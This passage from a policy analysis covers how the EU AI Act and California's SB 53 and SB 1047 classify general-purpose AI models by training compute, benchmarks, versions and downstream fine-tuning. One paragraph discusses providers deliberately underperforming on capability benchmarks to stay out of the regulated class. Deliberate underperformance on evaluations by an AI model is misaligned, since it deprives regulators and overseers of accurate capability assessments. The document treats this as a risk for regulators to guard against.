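But a relative threshold is only attractive if the danger is relative too. A model that can guide an amateur through making a nerve agent doesn't become harmless when a competitor trains a model twenty times larger, yet a new model with the same abilities would then fall outside the class. The same objection applies to the definition in Article 3(64), and it's a good reason to set a capability threshold in each dangerous domain alongside any measure of who is at the frontier.

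### How good a proxy is compute?

Training compute can also be a poor guide to an individual model's capability. In Burden and colleagues' tests of generality, a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored higher than the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The presumption covers Llama 3.1, which would reach 10^25 FLOP after about 4 trillion training tokens, because Meta has reported using more than 15 trillion. It almost certainly doesn't cover the distilled model, which would need about 120 trillion tokens to reach the same threshold.

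Across many models, more compute tends to mean more capability, and two models don't refute that. But they show where compute is weakest as a proxy for capability. A distilled model benefits from training that another developer did, and a reasoning model gets better answers by using more compute after training. Both techniques became common after the drafters chose the 10^25 threshold.

### The dispute over updating the EU figure

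Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall" amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It does this by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that it can adopt without reopening the whole law.

Early in 2026, the Commission listed a review of the compute threshold among its priorities for the year, according to an internal note seen by the news service MLex and reported in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The same list gave low priority to work on the systemic-risk criteria. By April, experts and EU governments had urged an update to the threshold, but the Commission had not committed to one, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). Bertuzzi wrote that the threshold was a product of 2023 technology and that tens of models were about to surpass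 it. He described the dispute as a test of whether the Act could adapt without becoming unpredictable.

The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which shows the Act as consolidated on 27 July 2026, still gives the threshold as 10^25 floating-point operations. The amending regulation that took effect that day postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, but Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains that it didn't suspend or defer the duties for general-purpose models.

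It isn't obvious whether an update should raise or lower the compute threshold. The recitals list algorithmic improvements as one reason to adjust it. Better algorithms let developers reach a given level of ability with less compute, so a regulator worried about that level should lower the threshold. But the Act's definition concerns the most advanced models, and the threshold should rise under that definition because their compute has been increasing quickly.

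Raising the threshold to 10^26 would cut the number of models above it at the end of 2026 from 77 to 24, according to Kumar and Manning's median estimates. Many of the models removed would be at least as capable as those that prompted the rule in 2023. If lawmakers were right to worry about models that capable, the appearance of stronger ones isn't a reason to stop worrying about them.

### Identifying high-impact capabilities from benchmarks

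The Act's main test is capability, and Article 51 calls for "indicators and benchmarks" to measure it. In October 2025 the Commission's Joint Research Centre released six studies by outside experts to inform this work. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), one of the six, combines a model's benchmark results into a single score.

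Their worked example uses four benchmarks:

- MMLU-Pro, which has multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects;
- GPQA-diamond, which has science questions that can take an expert more than half an hour;
- MATH-level-5, the hardest part of a set of mathematics problems;
- HumanEval, which tests short programming tasks.

The method begins with a table of results for more than 30 models. For each benchmark *i*, the analyst subtracts the average result *mᵢ* from a model's result *xᵢ* and divides by the spread *sᵢ*, so that all the benchmarks are on a common scale. Principal component analysis then finds the weights *pᵢ* for which the combined score varies most across the models:

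Score = Σ pᵢ × (xᵢ − mᵢ) / sᵢ

A model that does well on one benchmark tends to do well on the others, so a weighted combination of its scores serves as a rough measure of general ability. In the study's example, the combined score is 3.27 × GPQA-diamond + 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 2.30 × MATH-level-5 + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25.

GPT-4o, the study's reference model, scores 0.99. A model with results of 75%, 50%, 60% and 90% would score about 1.50 and so count as having high-impact capabilities.

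Hobbhahn and colleagues would test in stages to keep costs down. A model that scored below 65% on MMLU-Pro would need no further testing. The next stage would use GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, with illustrative cut-offs of 40% and 45%. Only models that passed this stage would take the remaining tests, including two more expensive ones that measure how well a model performs software or machine-learning engineering tasks.

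Benchmark scores would identify the distilled model that a compute threshold would miss. They also reflect the quality of the training data, which a count of operations can't. But the scores only rank models. Somebody still has to decide where in the ranking the class begins, so the figure of 0.99 is as much a policy choice as 10^25. Hobbhahn and colleagues leave the choice of reference model to the enforcement authority and mention OpenAI's o1 and Claude Sonnet 4 as other possibilities. They would update the threshold every six months so that it separates the least capable of the "most advanced" models from the most capable of the rest, but the authority would already have to know which models are the most advanced.

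The statistics may also add less than they appear to. The study includes a simpler version that puts every benchmark on a scale from 0 to 1, and the weights in that version are almost exactly equal. This makes it close to the plain average that Burden and colleagues reject in their study for the same collection.

Benchmarks also become outdated quickly. In May 2025, Hobbhahn and colleagues thought HumanEval might already be too easy to separate the best models. They also proposed a subset of SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software faults. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit concluding that SWE-bench Verified was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. Updating the benchmarks every six months would deal with this, but a provider whose training run takes several months might then start under one test and finish under another.

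Providers could also score badly on purpose. Hobbhahn and colleagues expect concern for reputation to discourage this, since customers would see a poor result as a sign of a poor model. If the regulator got a much better result with the same method, the regulator's result would take precedence. This is a reasonable safeguard for question-and-answer tests with fixed instructions. Hobbhahn and colleagues admit that providers could hold back more easily on tests of agents, where results depend heavily on the surrounding software.

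A regulator also can't use a single score for general ability to identify a model that is exceptional at hacking but ordinary at everything else. Identifying one would require something closer to the separate domains in company policies.

### The case for keeping compute

SB 53 lists useful criteria for a workable threshold. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definition of a frontier model. According to the text published by AGORA, the department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how complicated that is to work out, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

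Compute does well on all of these. A developer can easily calculate it before training, and outsiders can often estimate it roughly. For example, the Epoch AI database that Kumar and Manning used has training-compute figures for about 450 models. Benchmarks require a finished model, or at least a forecast of how it will perform.

Early warning of a model's class is valuable because some duties apply before release. If a provider learned the class only by testing the finished weights, it would not have known during training that it had to protect them from theft.

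A provider whose model is wrongly included in the EU's class because of its compute knows about it and has every incentive to object, whereas the Commission can designate a wrongly excluded model only after someone notices it. This favours a fairly low compute threshold for notification, with capability tests to decide which notified models belong in the class and a separate search for small models that the threshold misses. Kumar and Manning likewise support using compute as an initial filter before closer scrutiny. The Act already provides the mechanisms for this, but they would work better if the Commission stopped treating successful rebuttals as exceptional and published the benchmark results it would accept.

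## When do several versions from one developer count as one model?

The EU's systemic-risk class applies to models, so the developer in the worked example has to know which of its releases count as the same model. The European Commission's view is that nearly all of them do, because it treats everything a provider does to a model after the large pre-training run begins as part of that model. This *lifecycle rule* is the Commission's interpretation of the AI Act, and the EU's Court of Justice could reject it.

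### Where a model's lifecycle begins

Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, all versions that a provider develops from the same large pre-training run, or has someone develop on its behalf, count as one model, whether the work happens before or after release. The large pre-training run is the foundational run that builds the model's general capabilities from a large amount of data. The model's lifecycle starts with this run, even if the provider runs smaller experiments first. Changes that an outside firm makes independently come under a separate test.

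The provider therefore writes one set of technical documentation for all the versions and keeps it up to date. It also publishes one summary of the training content and can use a single copyright policy for every model it makes. If the model is in the top class, the provider must continuously assess and reduce its risks, and do so more thoroughly at regular intervals and before key decisions.

The rule also affects when duties fall due. In the Act, "placing on the market" means making a model available in the EU for the first time. If every later version counts as the same model, this happens only once, so duties due before that point don't arise again for later versions, which are subject only to the continuing duties.

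The same logic gives new versions of older models more time to comply with the Act. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027, and the Commission applies this to such models "throughout their entire lifecycle". If a provider released a model in June 2025 and has since doubled its training compute with reinforcement learning, the 2026 version still counts as the June 2025 model, so the provider has until August 2027. A competitor that began a fresh pre-training run in autumn 2025 had to comply from the new model's first release. Until August 2027, providers therefore benefit from building on an old base model.

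Even in 2027, the Commission won't require providers of these older models to retrain them or remove what they have learned if that is impossible for past actions, or if information about the training data is missing or disproportionately hard to retrieve. Providers must disclose and justify any such case.

### The test that the Commission dropped

The Commission consulted on a narrower rule in April 2025. In the EU AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines*, the Commission's enforcement office for general-purpose models separated "distinct models" from "model versions". Another large pre-training run by the same provider always produced a distinct model. A smaller change did so only if it used more than a third of the compute threshold for the relevant class:

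- about 3 × 10^21 FLOP for the duties on all general-purpose models, since the proposed threshold was then 10^22;
- about 3 × 10^24 FLOP for the systemic-risk duties, because the office would presume that a change of that size significantly altered the risk.

Each distinct model needed its own documentation and risk assessment. For a new version, the provider would update the documentation, but would update the risk assessment only if the change warranted it.

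These thresholds were fixed amounts, so they would have been very low relative to a large model's training compute. The base model in the worked example took 1.32 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and 3 × 10^24 FLOP is a little over 2% of that. Its developer used 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP for post-training alone. A second round of that size after release would have created a distinct model under the draft, but it doesn't under the final guidelines.

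Under the draft, the same release could also count as a distinct model for one purpose and a version for another. The distilled student's own training took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. If the AI Office had treated distillation as a modification of the base model, the student would have been a distinct model for documentation but only a version for systemic risk.

The final guidelines contain no such test for a provider's own changes. The Commission says it reads "model" broadly because distillation, quantisation and merging make it hard to draw a clear boundary. This is a fair reason for caution, but it doesn't explain why a compute test is still suitable when an outside firm makes the change.

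Recital 97 of the Act makes the new position harder to defend, because it allows for models being "modified or fine-tuned into new models" and doesn't limit this to changes by outside firms. In its draft guidelines, the AI Office applied the recital to providers' own changes, but the final guidelines quote the phrase about new models only in the section on downstream modifiers. Sun and colleagues observe that the Act never clearly defines an AI model, so the text doesn't settle which reading is right.

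Dropping the test also left a gap. A developer might train its finished model on another 20 trillion tokens of general text, using as much compute as the original pre-training. This could count as further development of the same model, because it starts from the old weights, or as a second foundational run, which would begin a new model. The draft would have treated the result as a distinct model either way. Under the final guidelines, the developer decides, at least until the Commission objects.

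### Counting the compute

Providers apply the thresholds using a compute total, which the European Commission measures in two ways. For a model outside the top class, training compute is the compute that directly contributed to updating the weights. To decide whether a model belongs in the top class, the provider adds up *cumulative* compute, which generally means all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities.

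| Compute spent on | Counts towards the cumulative total? | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning | Yes | All of it updates the weights |
| Generating synthetic training data that isn't public | Yes | If the provider generates 100 samples and keeps 10, all 100 count |
| Training weights that the provider later merges, averages or starts from | Yes | The merging itself may cost almost nothing |
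| Generating synthetic data that is public | No | A provider may be unable to tell it from other public data |
| Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) | No | They diagnose the model without improving it |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | No | They help only through what people learn from them |
| Training the teacher in a distillation | No | This holds even if the teacher is the model in question |
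| Training auxiliary models, such as one that scores answers during reinforcement learning | No | This holds even if the auxiliary is the model in question |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No | |

Every operation counts equally, whatever its numerical precision. The Commission tells providers below the threshold to keep monitoring their compute throughout the lifecycle, although Recital 111 describes the total as covering work done "prior to deployment", which might suggest that the count stops at release.

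Under the rule on merging, if a provider separately pre-trains two models with 6 × 10^24 FLOP each and then averages their weights, the merged model's total is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which exceeds the 10^25 threshold even though neither parent does. If the parents were instead two fine-tuned copies of one base model, it would make sense to count their shared pre-training once, though the Commission doesn't address this. The lifecycle rule doesn't help classify a model merged from two large pre-training runs, because the model could belong to the lifecycle of either one.

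Estimates may be wrong by up to 30%. A provider that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith could have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. The provider has to document its assumptions, so the Commission could at least check how it arrived at the lower figure.

### The quantised copy, the vetted-user version and the student

Two of the developer's three derivatives clearly count as the same model as the original. The quantised copy does because it adds almost no compute and comes after the pre-training run. The vetted-user version does too, whether the developer switched off a filter or trained the model to refuse less. This is an advantage of the lifecycle rule, since outsiders often can't tell which method a developer used.

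The student is much harder to classify. The Commission lists distillation among the techniques a provider may use to develop "a model", just before it adopts its broad reading of the word, which suggests that the student is part of the base model. But the developer trained the student on 15 trillion tokens to give it general capabilities, which fits the Commission's description of a large pre-training run. And if a student always belonged to its teacher's lifecycle, there would be little point in a rule about whether the teacher's training counts towards the student's total.

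If the student is part of the base model, it's in the systemic-risk class along with everything else in that lifecycle. If it's a separate model, it needs its own documentation, and its class depends on its compute. Training the eight-billion-parameter student takes only about 7% of the 10^25 FLOP threshold. However, if the teacher model generated all 15 trillion tokens of the student's training text and the developer keeps that text private, generating it adds about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which brings the student to about three times the threshold. If the developer publishes the text, that compute no longer counts and the student falls back to 7%, even though its weights and abilities are the same.

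In another form of distillation, the teacher processes existing text and the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. The Commission excludes the compute for training a teacher, but its list doesn't mention the compute for running one in this way. The teacher's probabilities contribute to what the student can do, so the compute used to produce them probably counts under the general rule.

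A student trained from random weights is probably best treated as a new model, because it has its own foundational training run. A student made by cutting down the teacher's network and then training what remains looks more like another version of the teacher. The Commission could remove the doubt with one worked example, as it did for transcription and chess models.

### When a new version needs a new assessment

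One model can still need several assessments. The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how providers of systemic-risk models can show that they comply with the Act. Its signatories promise light evaluations throughout the lifecycle, at trigger points that each developer sets and justifies in its safety framework. A trigger point can be a date, an amount of training compute, a stage of development, or a change in who has access or what tools the model can use.

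A signatory must carry out a full risk assessment before it first places the model on the market, and again whenever it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for calling the risks acceptable has become materially weaker. Samwald and colleagues give examples such as further post-training, access to more tools, or more computation per answer, if these materially change what the model can do. Some of these changes leave the weights unchanged. If the signatory deliberately makes a change that requires a new assessment, it must finish the assessment and update its report to the AI Office before releasing the new version. Signatories also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with a few exceptions.

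This closes most of the gap left by a single "placing on the market". But each developer sets its own trigger points and judges whether a change is material, so a developer that wants to release quickly can decide that its update was minor.

California also requires new reports without deciding whether a modified model counts as a new one. Under SB 53, a developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model" (quoted in Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). That phrase includes no figure for compute or test scores. The statute uses a similar term, "material modification", for changes to a developer's safety framework, but doesn't define it (DLA Piper, 2025). A quantised copy is presumably not a substantial modification. The vetted-user version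 might be, although a developer that had only switched off a filter could argue that it hadn't modified the model.

EU law takes a different approach to high-risk AI *systems*, such as the triage program described earlier. As Ferrario explains, a change counts as a "substantial modification" if the provider didn't plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's intended purpose. The changed system then counts as new, and its provider must complete a new assessment and wait for a new certificate. This gives firms a reason to dispute whether a changed system is new.

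### "Similarly safe or safer" models

A full assessment of every small variant would waste effort, so the code has a shortcut. A signatory can compare a model with a "safe reference model" and claim that it's "similarly safe or safer" with regard to a particular risk, such as cyberattacks. Samwald and colleagues set three conditions:

- the signatory foresees no materially different way for the harm to come about;
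- the model scores no higher than the reference on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin or minor gains that don't materially raise the risk;
- no known difference in architecture, abilities, tools or safeguards is likely to raise the risk materially.

The signatory must also know the reference model well, which it normally does only for its own models. If the claim succeeds, the signatory has fewer duties. For example, it does not have to publish a summary of its report on the model or give independent researchers free access for testing. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, it also does not have to have outside evaluators test the model before release.

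If the base model is the reference, the quantised copy should pass easily. The vetted-user version would get the same benchmark scores but would probably fail the safeguards condition. The student would probably score lower than the base model, but it might still fail if the developer offered its weights for download, because anyone could then remove its safeguards.

The weak point is that a provider can compare a new model with one that nobody ever assessed under the code. A model can serve as a reference if it has completed the full risk assessment or was on the market before the code's safety chapter came out in July 2025, as long as the signatory has enough information about it and no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. This matters less as models become more capable, because a new model must score no higher than the mid-2025 model it is compared with.

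### Should different safeguards make two models?

In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. They are separate products for customers but count as one model under the code, because Samwald and colleagues treat releases "with different safety and/or security mitigations" as versions of the same model.

There is a good argument for counting versions that differ only in their safeguards as one model. A thief who copied the weights would get the same underlying abilities from either version. And if stronger safeguards made a separate model, a provider could argue that its guarded version was safe enough to leave the systemic-risk class. The Commission rejects that argument for single models, and it would be odd to accept it just because the provider gave the guarded version a different name.

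The argument for counting the two versions as separate models is that they pose different risks to the public. A reassuring test of the guarded version is weak evidence that the other is safe, and after an incident, investigators need to know which version was involved.

The code uses "model" in two senses. In risk assessment, it means all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced, the most widely used and those with the fewest safeguards. When a signatory compares models, the word means a single version. Anthropic couldn't, for instance, treat Mythos 5.1 as similarly safe just because Fable 5.1 had passed. A pass for Mythos 5.1 wouldn't automatically show that Fable 5.1 is similarly safe either. If a developer gives the less guarded version only to vetted customers, the case for its safety depends partly on the vetting, which doesn't apply to a version that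 anyone can use.

The code exempts a model from its security commitment if the model is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This comparison also concerns a single version, so a developer could be exempt from protecting a weak student model against theft while still having to protect its teacher, even if both are legally the same model.

Safeguards shouldn't affect how many models a provider is counted as having, but they should affect how many versions it tests and describes. The code already requires signatories to tell the AI Office how their versions differ in safeguards and risks.

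### What the lifecycle rule gains and what it costs

The usual argument for a broad rule is that it stops providers from splitting one model into several to stay under a threshold. Suppose a provider pre-trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and releases it, then adds 4 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning and sells the result as a new model. If the provider could count the two stages separately, neither would exceed the 10^25 threshold. Under the lifecycle rule, both stages count toward one model, and the total of 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP exceeds the threshold.

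Compute accounting alone would give the same total as the lifecycle rule, since the training behind any reused weights counts anyway. The lifecycle rule adds that the earlier version, if it's still on sale, also belongs to a systemic-risk model. The rule doesn't prevent a developer from distilling the large model into a student and claiming that the student is separate, which looks like the most useful way to evade it.

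A stronger argument for the rule is that it removes a boundary that firms would otherwise try to exploit. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) describes how a firm using a high-risk system might adjust it with special prompts instead of fine-tuning, even if the effect was the same, so it could deny having substantially modified it. Under the rule, a provider updating its own general-purpose model gains nothing by disguising the change this way.

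The drawback is that one label can cover very large changes. In the worked example, Firm A used 5 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning, enough for the Commission to expect a significant change in the model and treat Firm A as a provider. If the original developer did the same training, the result would still count as the old model. That makes sense for deciding who is responsible, because the developer already answers for the model. It's less helpful to a hospital supplier that built a product on last year's version and needs to know whether its test results still hold.

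The code's triggers reduce this drawback only for systemic-risk models. The European Commission notes that the safety chapter is relevant only to the few providers of such models. A provider that transforms any other general-purpose model has to update the documentation but has no equivalent duty to reassess the risks. Requiring a version number and a public list of changes for every general-purpose model would be an inexpensive improvement, since signatories already keep both for the reports they send to the AI Office.

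## When does a fine-tuned model count as a new model, and who answers for it?

According to the European Commission, a model remains the same model when its developer trains it further, but may become a new one when an outside firm does the same training. If the change is large enough, the Commission treats the outside firm as the altered model's provider, with a provider's duties under the AI Act. Otherwise, the firm has none of those duties, and it's unclear who has them.

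### The one-third rule

The AI Act does not set out when a downstream modifier becomes a provider, so the European Commission supplies a test. A modifier becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission cites the Blue Guide, the EU's general guide to product law, under which a product may count as new after an overhaul meant to change its performance, purpose or type.

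A firm can't measure such a change before making it, so the Commission adds an indicator based on compute. It expects a significant change when

(compute used for the modification) ÷ (training compute of the original model) > 1/3

This *one-third rule* is only indicative. A firm could exceed the threshold and barely change the model, or stay far below it and greatly change the model's risks. The Commission allows for exceptions in both directions when it tests whether a model is general-purpose, but it mentions none for modifiers. In its FAQ, it even says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when" they use more than a third of the original model's training compute. Under the guidelines, however, a firm that used little compute to train away a model's refusals could also become its provider, at least in principle, because a significant change in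 systemic risk is enough.

The journal article *The regulation of fine-tuning* proposes a hybrid legal test in which compute is only one element. The Commission's wording seems to require a similar test, but the Commission hasn't explained how a firm below the compute threshold would be able to tell that its change was significant.

The test also applies whether or not a change makes the model safer. If a firm used half as much compute as the original training run to remove knowledge of weapons chemistry from a systemic-risk model, it would become a provider with the full set of duties.

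### Why the line is relative

The Commission wants to treat large and small models equally. Fully fine-tuning a dense model with P parameters on D′ tokens takes about 6 × P × D′ FLOP, by the approximation C ≈ 6 × P × D. Dividing this by the original model's training compute cancels P and leaves D′/D. The one-third rule therefore depends, in effect, on whether the modifier trained on a third as much data as the original developer. A fixed compute threshold would be easier to exceed with a large model than with a small one, even on the same data.

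The base model in the worked example took 1.32 × 10^26 FLOP to train, which corresponds to 22 trillion tokens for a model of its size. A modifier would have to train it on more than 7.3 trillion tokens to cross the threshold, far more than specialising the model for one industry would require.

With reinforcement learning, a firm can spend an enormous amount of compute on a fairly small set of problems, because the model generates its own answers during training. The Commission justifies a modifier's copyright and data-summary duties partly by its expectation that a modification above the threshold will have used a lot of data. But Firm A, which used reinforcement learning, might have almost nothing to put in its summary.

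It's also unclear how much of that compute counts. For models outside the systemic-risk class, only compute that directly updates the weights counts, so a modifier could leave out the compute used to generate answers and report a much lower figure. The cumulative measure used for systemic-risk models makes that harder.

### What a new provider must do

Once a modifier becomes a provider, its ordinary duties cover only the modification. It can supplement the existing technical documentation with information about its changes, and its copyright policy and training summary need only cover the data it used. If it's based outside the EU, it must normally also appoint a representative in the EU.

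A modifier of a systemic-risk model has many more duties, because the Commission presumes that the altered model also has high-impact capabilities. The modifier must notify the Commission and meet the other obligations for systemic-risk models. It can probably contest the presumption in its notification, as other providers can, for instance by showing that specialised training damaged the model's other abilities.

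artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* says such a modifier must comply fully with the systemic-risk duties. That makes sense, because a new skill may be dangerous only in combination with what the model could already do. A firm that taught a model to run laboratory equipment couldn't sensibly assess that skill while ignoring the model's knowledge of chemistry.

Modifiers may also have less time to comply than the original provider. The August 2027 deadline for older models covers later versions by the same provider. But an outside firm that crosses the one-third threshold becomes the provider of a newly released model, so it presumably has to comply immediately.

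The guidelines containing these rules are dated 18 July 2025 on the European Commission's download page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). Mayer Brown gives the date as 18 July 2026 in one passage, which looks like an error in the year, and as 28 April 2026 in another. In July 2025, the Commission formally approved only the content of a draft. A version dated 19 November 2025, C(2025) 7719, appears to be the formal adoption of that draft, which would make it the one to cite.

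### The three outside firms

The worked example has three downstream modifiers. Their position depends partly on whether they know how much compute the original developer used.

| Modifier | Compute used (FLOP) | Share of original | If the original's compute is known (line at 4.4 × 10^25) | If it's unknown (line at 3.3 × 10^24) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital supplier | 6 × 10^21 | 0.005% | Not a provider | Not a provider |
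| Firm A | 5 × 10^25 | 38% | Provider | Provider |
| Firm B | 2 × 10^25 | 15% | Not a provider | Provider |

The last column uses the Commission's fallback for a modifier who can't be expected to know the original model's compute and can't estimate it. The Commission substitutes the threshold for the original's class, so the cutoff is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

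Firm B has no provider duties if it knows the original model's compute. If it doesn't, it has the full systemic-risk duties, because it used six times the fallback amount. The fallback is cautious for models presumed to pose systemic risk because of their compute, since these must have used more than 10^25 FLOP. But it isn't always cautious, because the Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk. If such a model took 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train, the actual limit would be 6.7 × 10^23, and a modifier who didn't know this could use five times as much before reaching the fallback.

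Firm B may be able to avoid the fallback, because it has the weights and can count the parameters. It only has to show that the original model used at least 6 × 10^25 FLOP, three times Firm B's own compute, so it doesn't need an exact figure. For a model with a trillion parameters, that means about 10 trillion training tokens, so a public statement that the developer used "well over 10 trillion" would be enough.

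The European Commission could remove most of this uncertainty with little effort by requiring providers to give modifiers a rounded compute figure, which would let modifiers apply the actual threshold. Its FAQ lists computational resources among the things a provider must document for the authorities, but not among those it must tell firms that build on the model. The AI Office may therefore have the figure that would settle Firm B's position.

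Firm A is above the threshold, but an honest error in estimating the original model's compute could make it appear to be below. If it estimated that compute at 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP, the true value would be within the 30% margin that the Commission allows. Firm A's own training compute would then come to 28% of the estimate, and it would conclude that it wasn't a provider.

The hospital supplier is far below both thresholds, but it would have crossed the April 2025 draft's fixed threshold of about 3 × 10^21 FLOP. Training on its billion tokens, roughly the text of 7,500 books, would have used twice that much compute. According to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines*, the draft threshold applied to outside modifiers too. A fixed threshold that low would have turned many firms doing routine specialisation on large models into providers.

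Some guidance still fails to distinguish the fixed and relative versions of the threshold. The overview by artificialintelligenceact.eu lists the two fallback figures as if they were the ordinary thresholds, so a reader in Firm B's position would wrongly conclude that it was a provider regardless of what it knew about the original model.

### Modifications that add up

Suppose one firm trains the base model further with 4 × 10^25 FLOP, releases the result, and later does the same again. Each step uses just over 30% of the original's compute, so neither crosses the threshold, but together they use 61%. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the guidelines don't specify whether to add such steps together. It advises modifiers to keep a running total, because the Commission emphasises the whole lifecycle and cumulative compute.

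The better reading is to add the two training steps together, since otherwise a firm could avoid the duties by splitting one training run in two. But the Commission would still have to decide what the firm must document after the second step. Recital 109 limits the duties to "that modification", which could mean both steps or only the one that crossed the threshold. If it means only the latter, the firm's summary could leave out the first step.

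The problem is harder if two firms modify the model in turn. The second firm starts with a model that has already used 1.72 × 10^26 FLOP. If that model counts as the "original", the threshold for becoming a provider rises to 5.7 × 10^25 FLOP, and the second firm's compute is only 23% of the original's. Each firm in a chain could then increase the total compute by up to a third without becoming a provider. Three such firms could bring the total to (4/3)³, or about 2.4, times the first developer's compute. If "original" always means the first developer's model, the threshold stays at 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, but three firms could still together double the total.

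When several firms fine-tune a model in turn, each may make a modest change and honestly check its own share. To catch the combined change, a regulator would have to compare the latest version with the first, and then decide whether the last firm should answer for everyone's work.

Small modifications can also push a model over the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP without making anyone its provider. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and an outside firm adds 2 × 10^24. The firm used only 22% as much compute as the developer, so it isn't a provider under the one-third rule. But the Commission counts the compute used to train any weights a model reuses, so the modified model's total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to presume it's a systemic-risk model. The original developer didn't make that version and may not know it exists. The Commission could close this gap by requiring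 anyone whose training takes a model over the threshold to notify it.

### Who answers below the line?

If the modifier isn't a provider, Orrick thinks the guidelines implicitly leave the original provider responsible, even for changes it didn't make. The Commission's reasoning offers some support for this. It justifies putting systemic-risk duties on those who make large changes partly on the grounds that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such changes will affect the risks. This suggests it expects the original provider to foresee the effects of smaller changes.

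It's reasonable to expect a developer to anticipate general dangers. A developer releasing downloadable weights knows that someone will try to remove the safeguards, and it can test what happens when they do. But it can't foresee the particular errors that a hospital supplier might introduce by training the model on poor discharge letters. The Act also doesn't require the supplier to tell the developer about its training data, as Orrick notes, so the developer may be unable to update its documentation.

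Orrick suggests dealing with this by contract. A provider could require modifiers to report their changes, allow audits, supply the necessary documents and cover any fines caused by their breaches. This works for commercial licences, but a model with such conditions might no longer count as free and open-source, and its provider could lose its exemption from some documentation duties. The European Commission allows open-source licences to include proportionate, safety-oriented restrictions on use, but a general right to audit every modifier would be hard to classify as one. The developer in the worked example wouldn't have this problem, because providers of systemic-risk models don't get the exemption.

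The hospital supplier may still have duties for its product. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* explains that changing a high-risk AI *system* and significantly changing a general-purpose *model* can each trigger duties separately. If the supplier sells a triage tool, it may have to show that the tool is accurate and safe, even though the supplier's training used only 0.005% of the original model's compute. The case for such duties is weaker when a firm distributes a lightly altered model that isn't part of a regulated product.

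Orrick also mentions a possible exception, based on the Blue Guide, for a licensee that markets the modified model under its own name or trademark. Read broadly, this exception would turn many firms that make only small changes into providers, since firms usually put their own names on what they sell. It also fits poorly with the Commission's statement that a modifier becomes a provider *only if* its change is significant. The two firms can agree in a licence that the licensee takes over as provider, but their agreement doesn't determine who the provider is under EU law.

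Many developers let customers upload data and fine-tune a model through an online service without receiving the weights. The Commission says control of the weights may be an important factor in deciding who modified the model. If the developer counts as the modifier, the result is another version of its own model, however much compute the customer paid for. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, a later AI Office FAQ similarly makes obligations depend on both the level of modification and operational control over the result.

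This makes sense because a developer that runs the service can inspect the training data, test the altered model and switch it off. It also means two customers who do identical training could have different duties, because one used the service and the other trained downloaded weights.

A firm can become a model's provider without altering the model. If a developer clearly rules out distribution and use of its model in the EU, and another firm builds the model into a product for the EU anyway, the Commission treats the second firm as the model's provider. If the hospital supplier did this, it would answer for the whole model, including its systemic risks. A modifier should therefore check whether the licence permits use in the EU before working out its share of the compute.

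### Two Californian approaches

California's vetoed SB 1047 set a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP for modifications. Firm A would have exceeded it and created a new covered model, assuming its training also met the bill's cost condition, while Firm B would have created only a "covered model derivative". Each of the two successive modifications of 4 × 10^25 FLOP would also have exceeded the threshold on its own, so there would have been no need to add them together.

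The drawback of a fixed line is that it becomes stricter as original models grow. For the base model in the worked example, 3 × 10^25 FLOP is 23% of the original training compute. For a base model trained with ten times as much compute, it would be 2.3%, and the EU's line would be at 4.4 × 10^26 FLOP.

SB 1047 was clearer about who is responsible for a fine-tuned model that falls below the threshold for a new model. Its duty of reasonable care covered derivatives as well as the developer's own model, so the original developer would have had to consider what others might do with the model. This would have been hardest for developers that release their weights, since they have the least control over later changes.

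SB 53, which did become law, is harder to interpret. Its threshold of 10^26 operations covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". On the most natural reading, a derivative's total includes the compute used to train its base model. The hospital supplier's version would then be a frontier model, because its base model had already passed the threshold.

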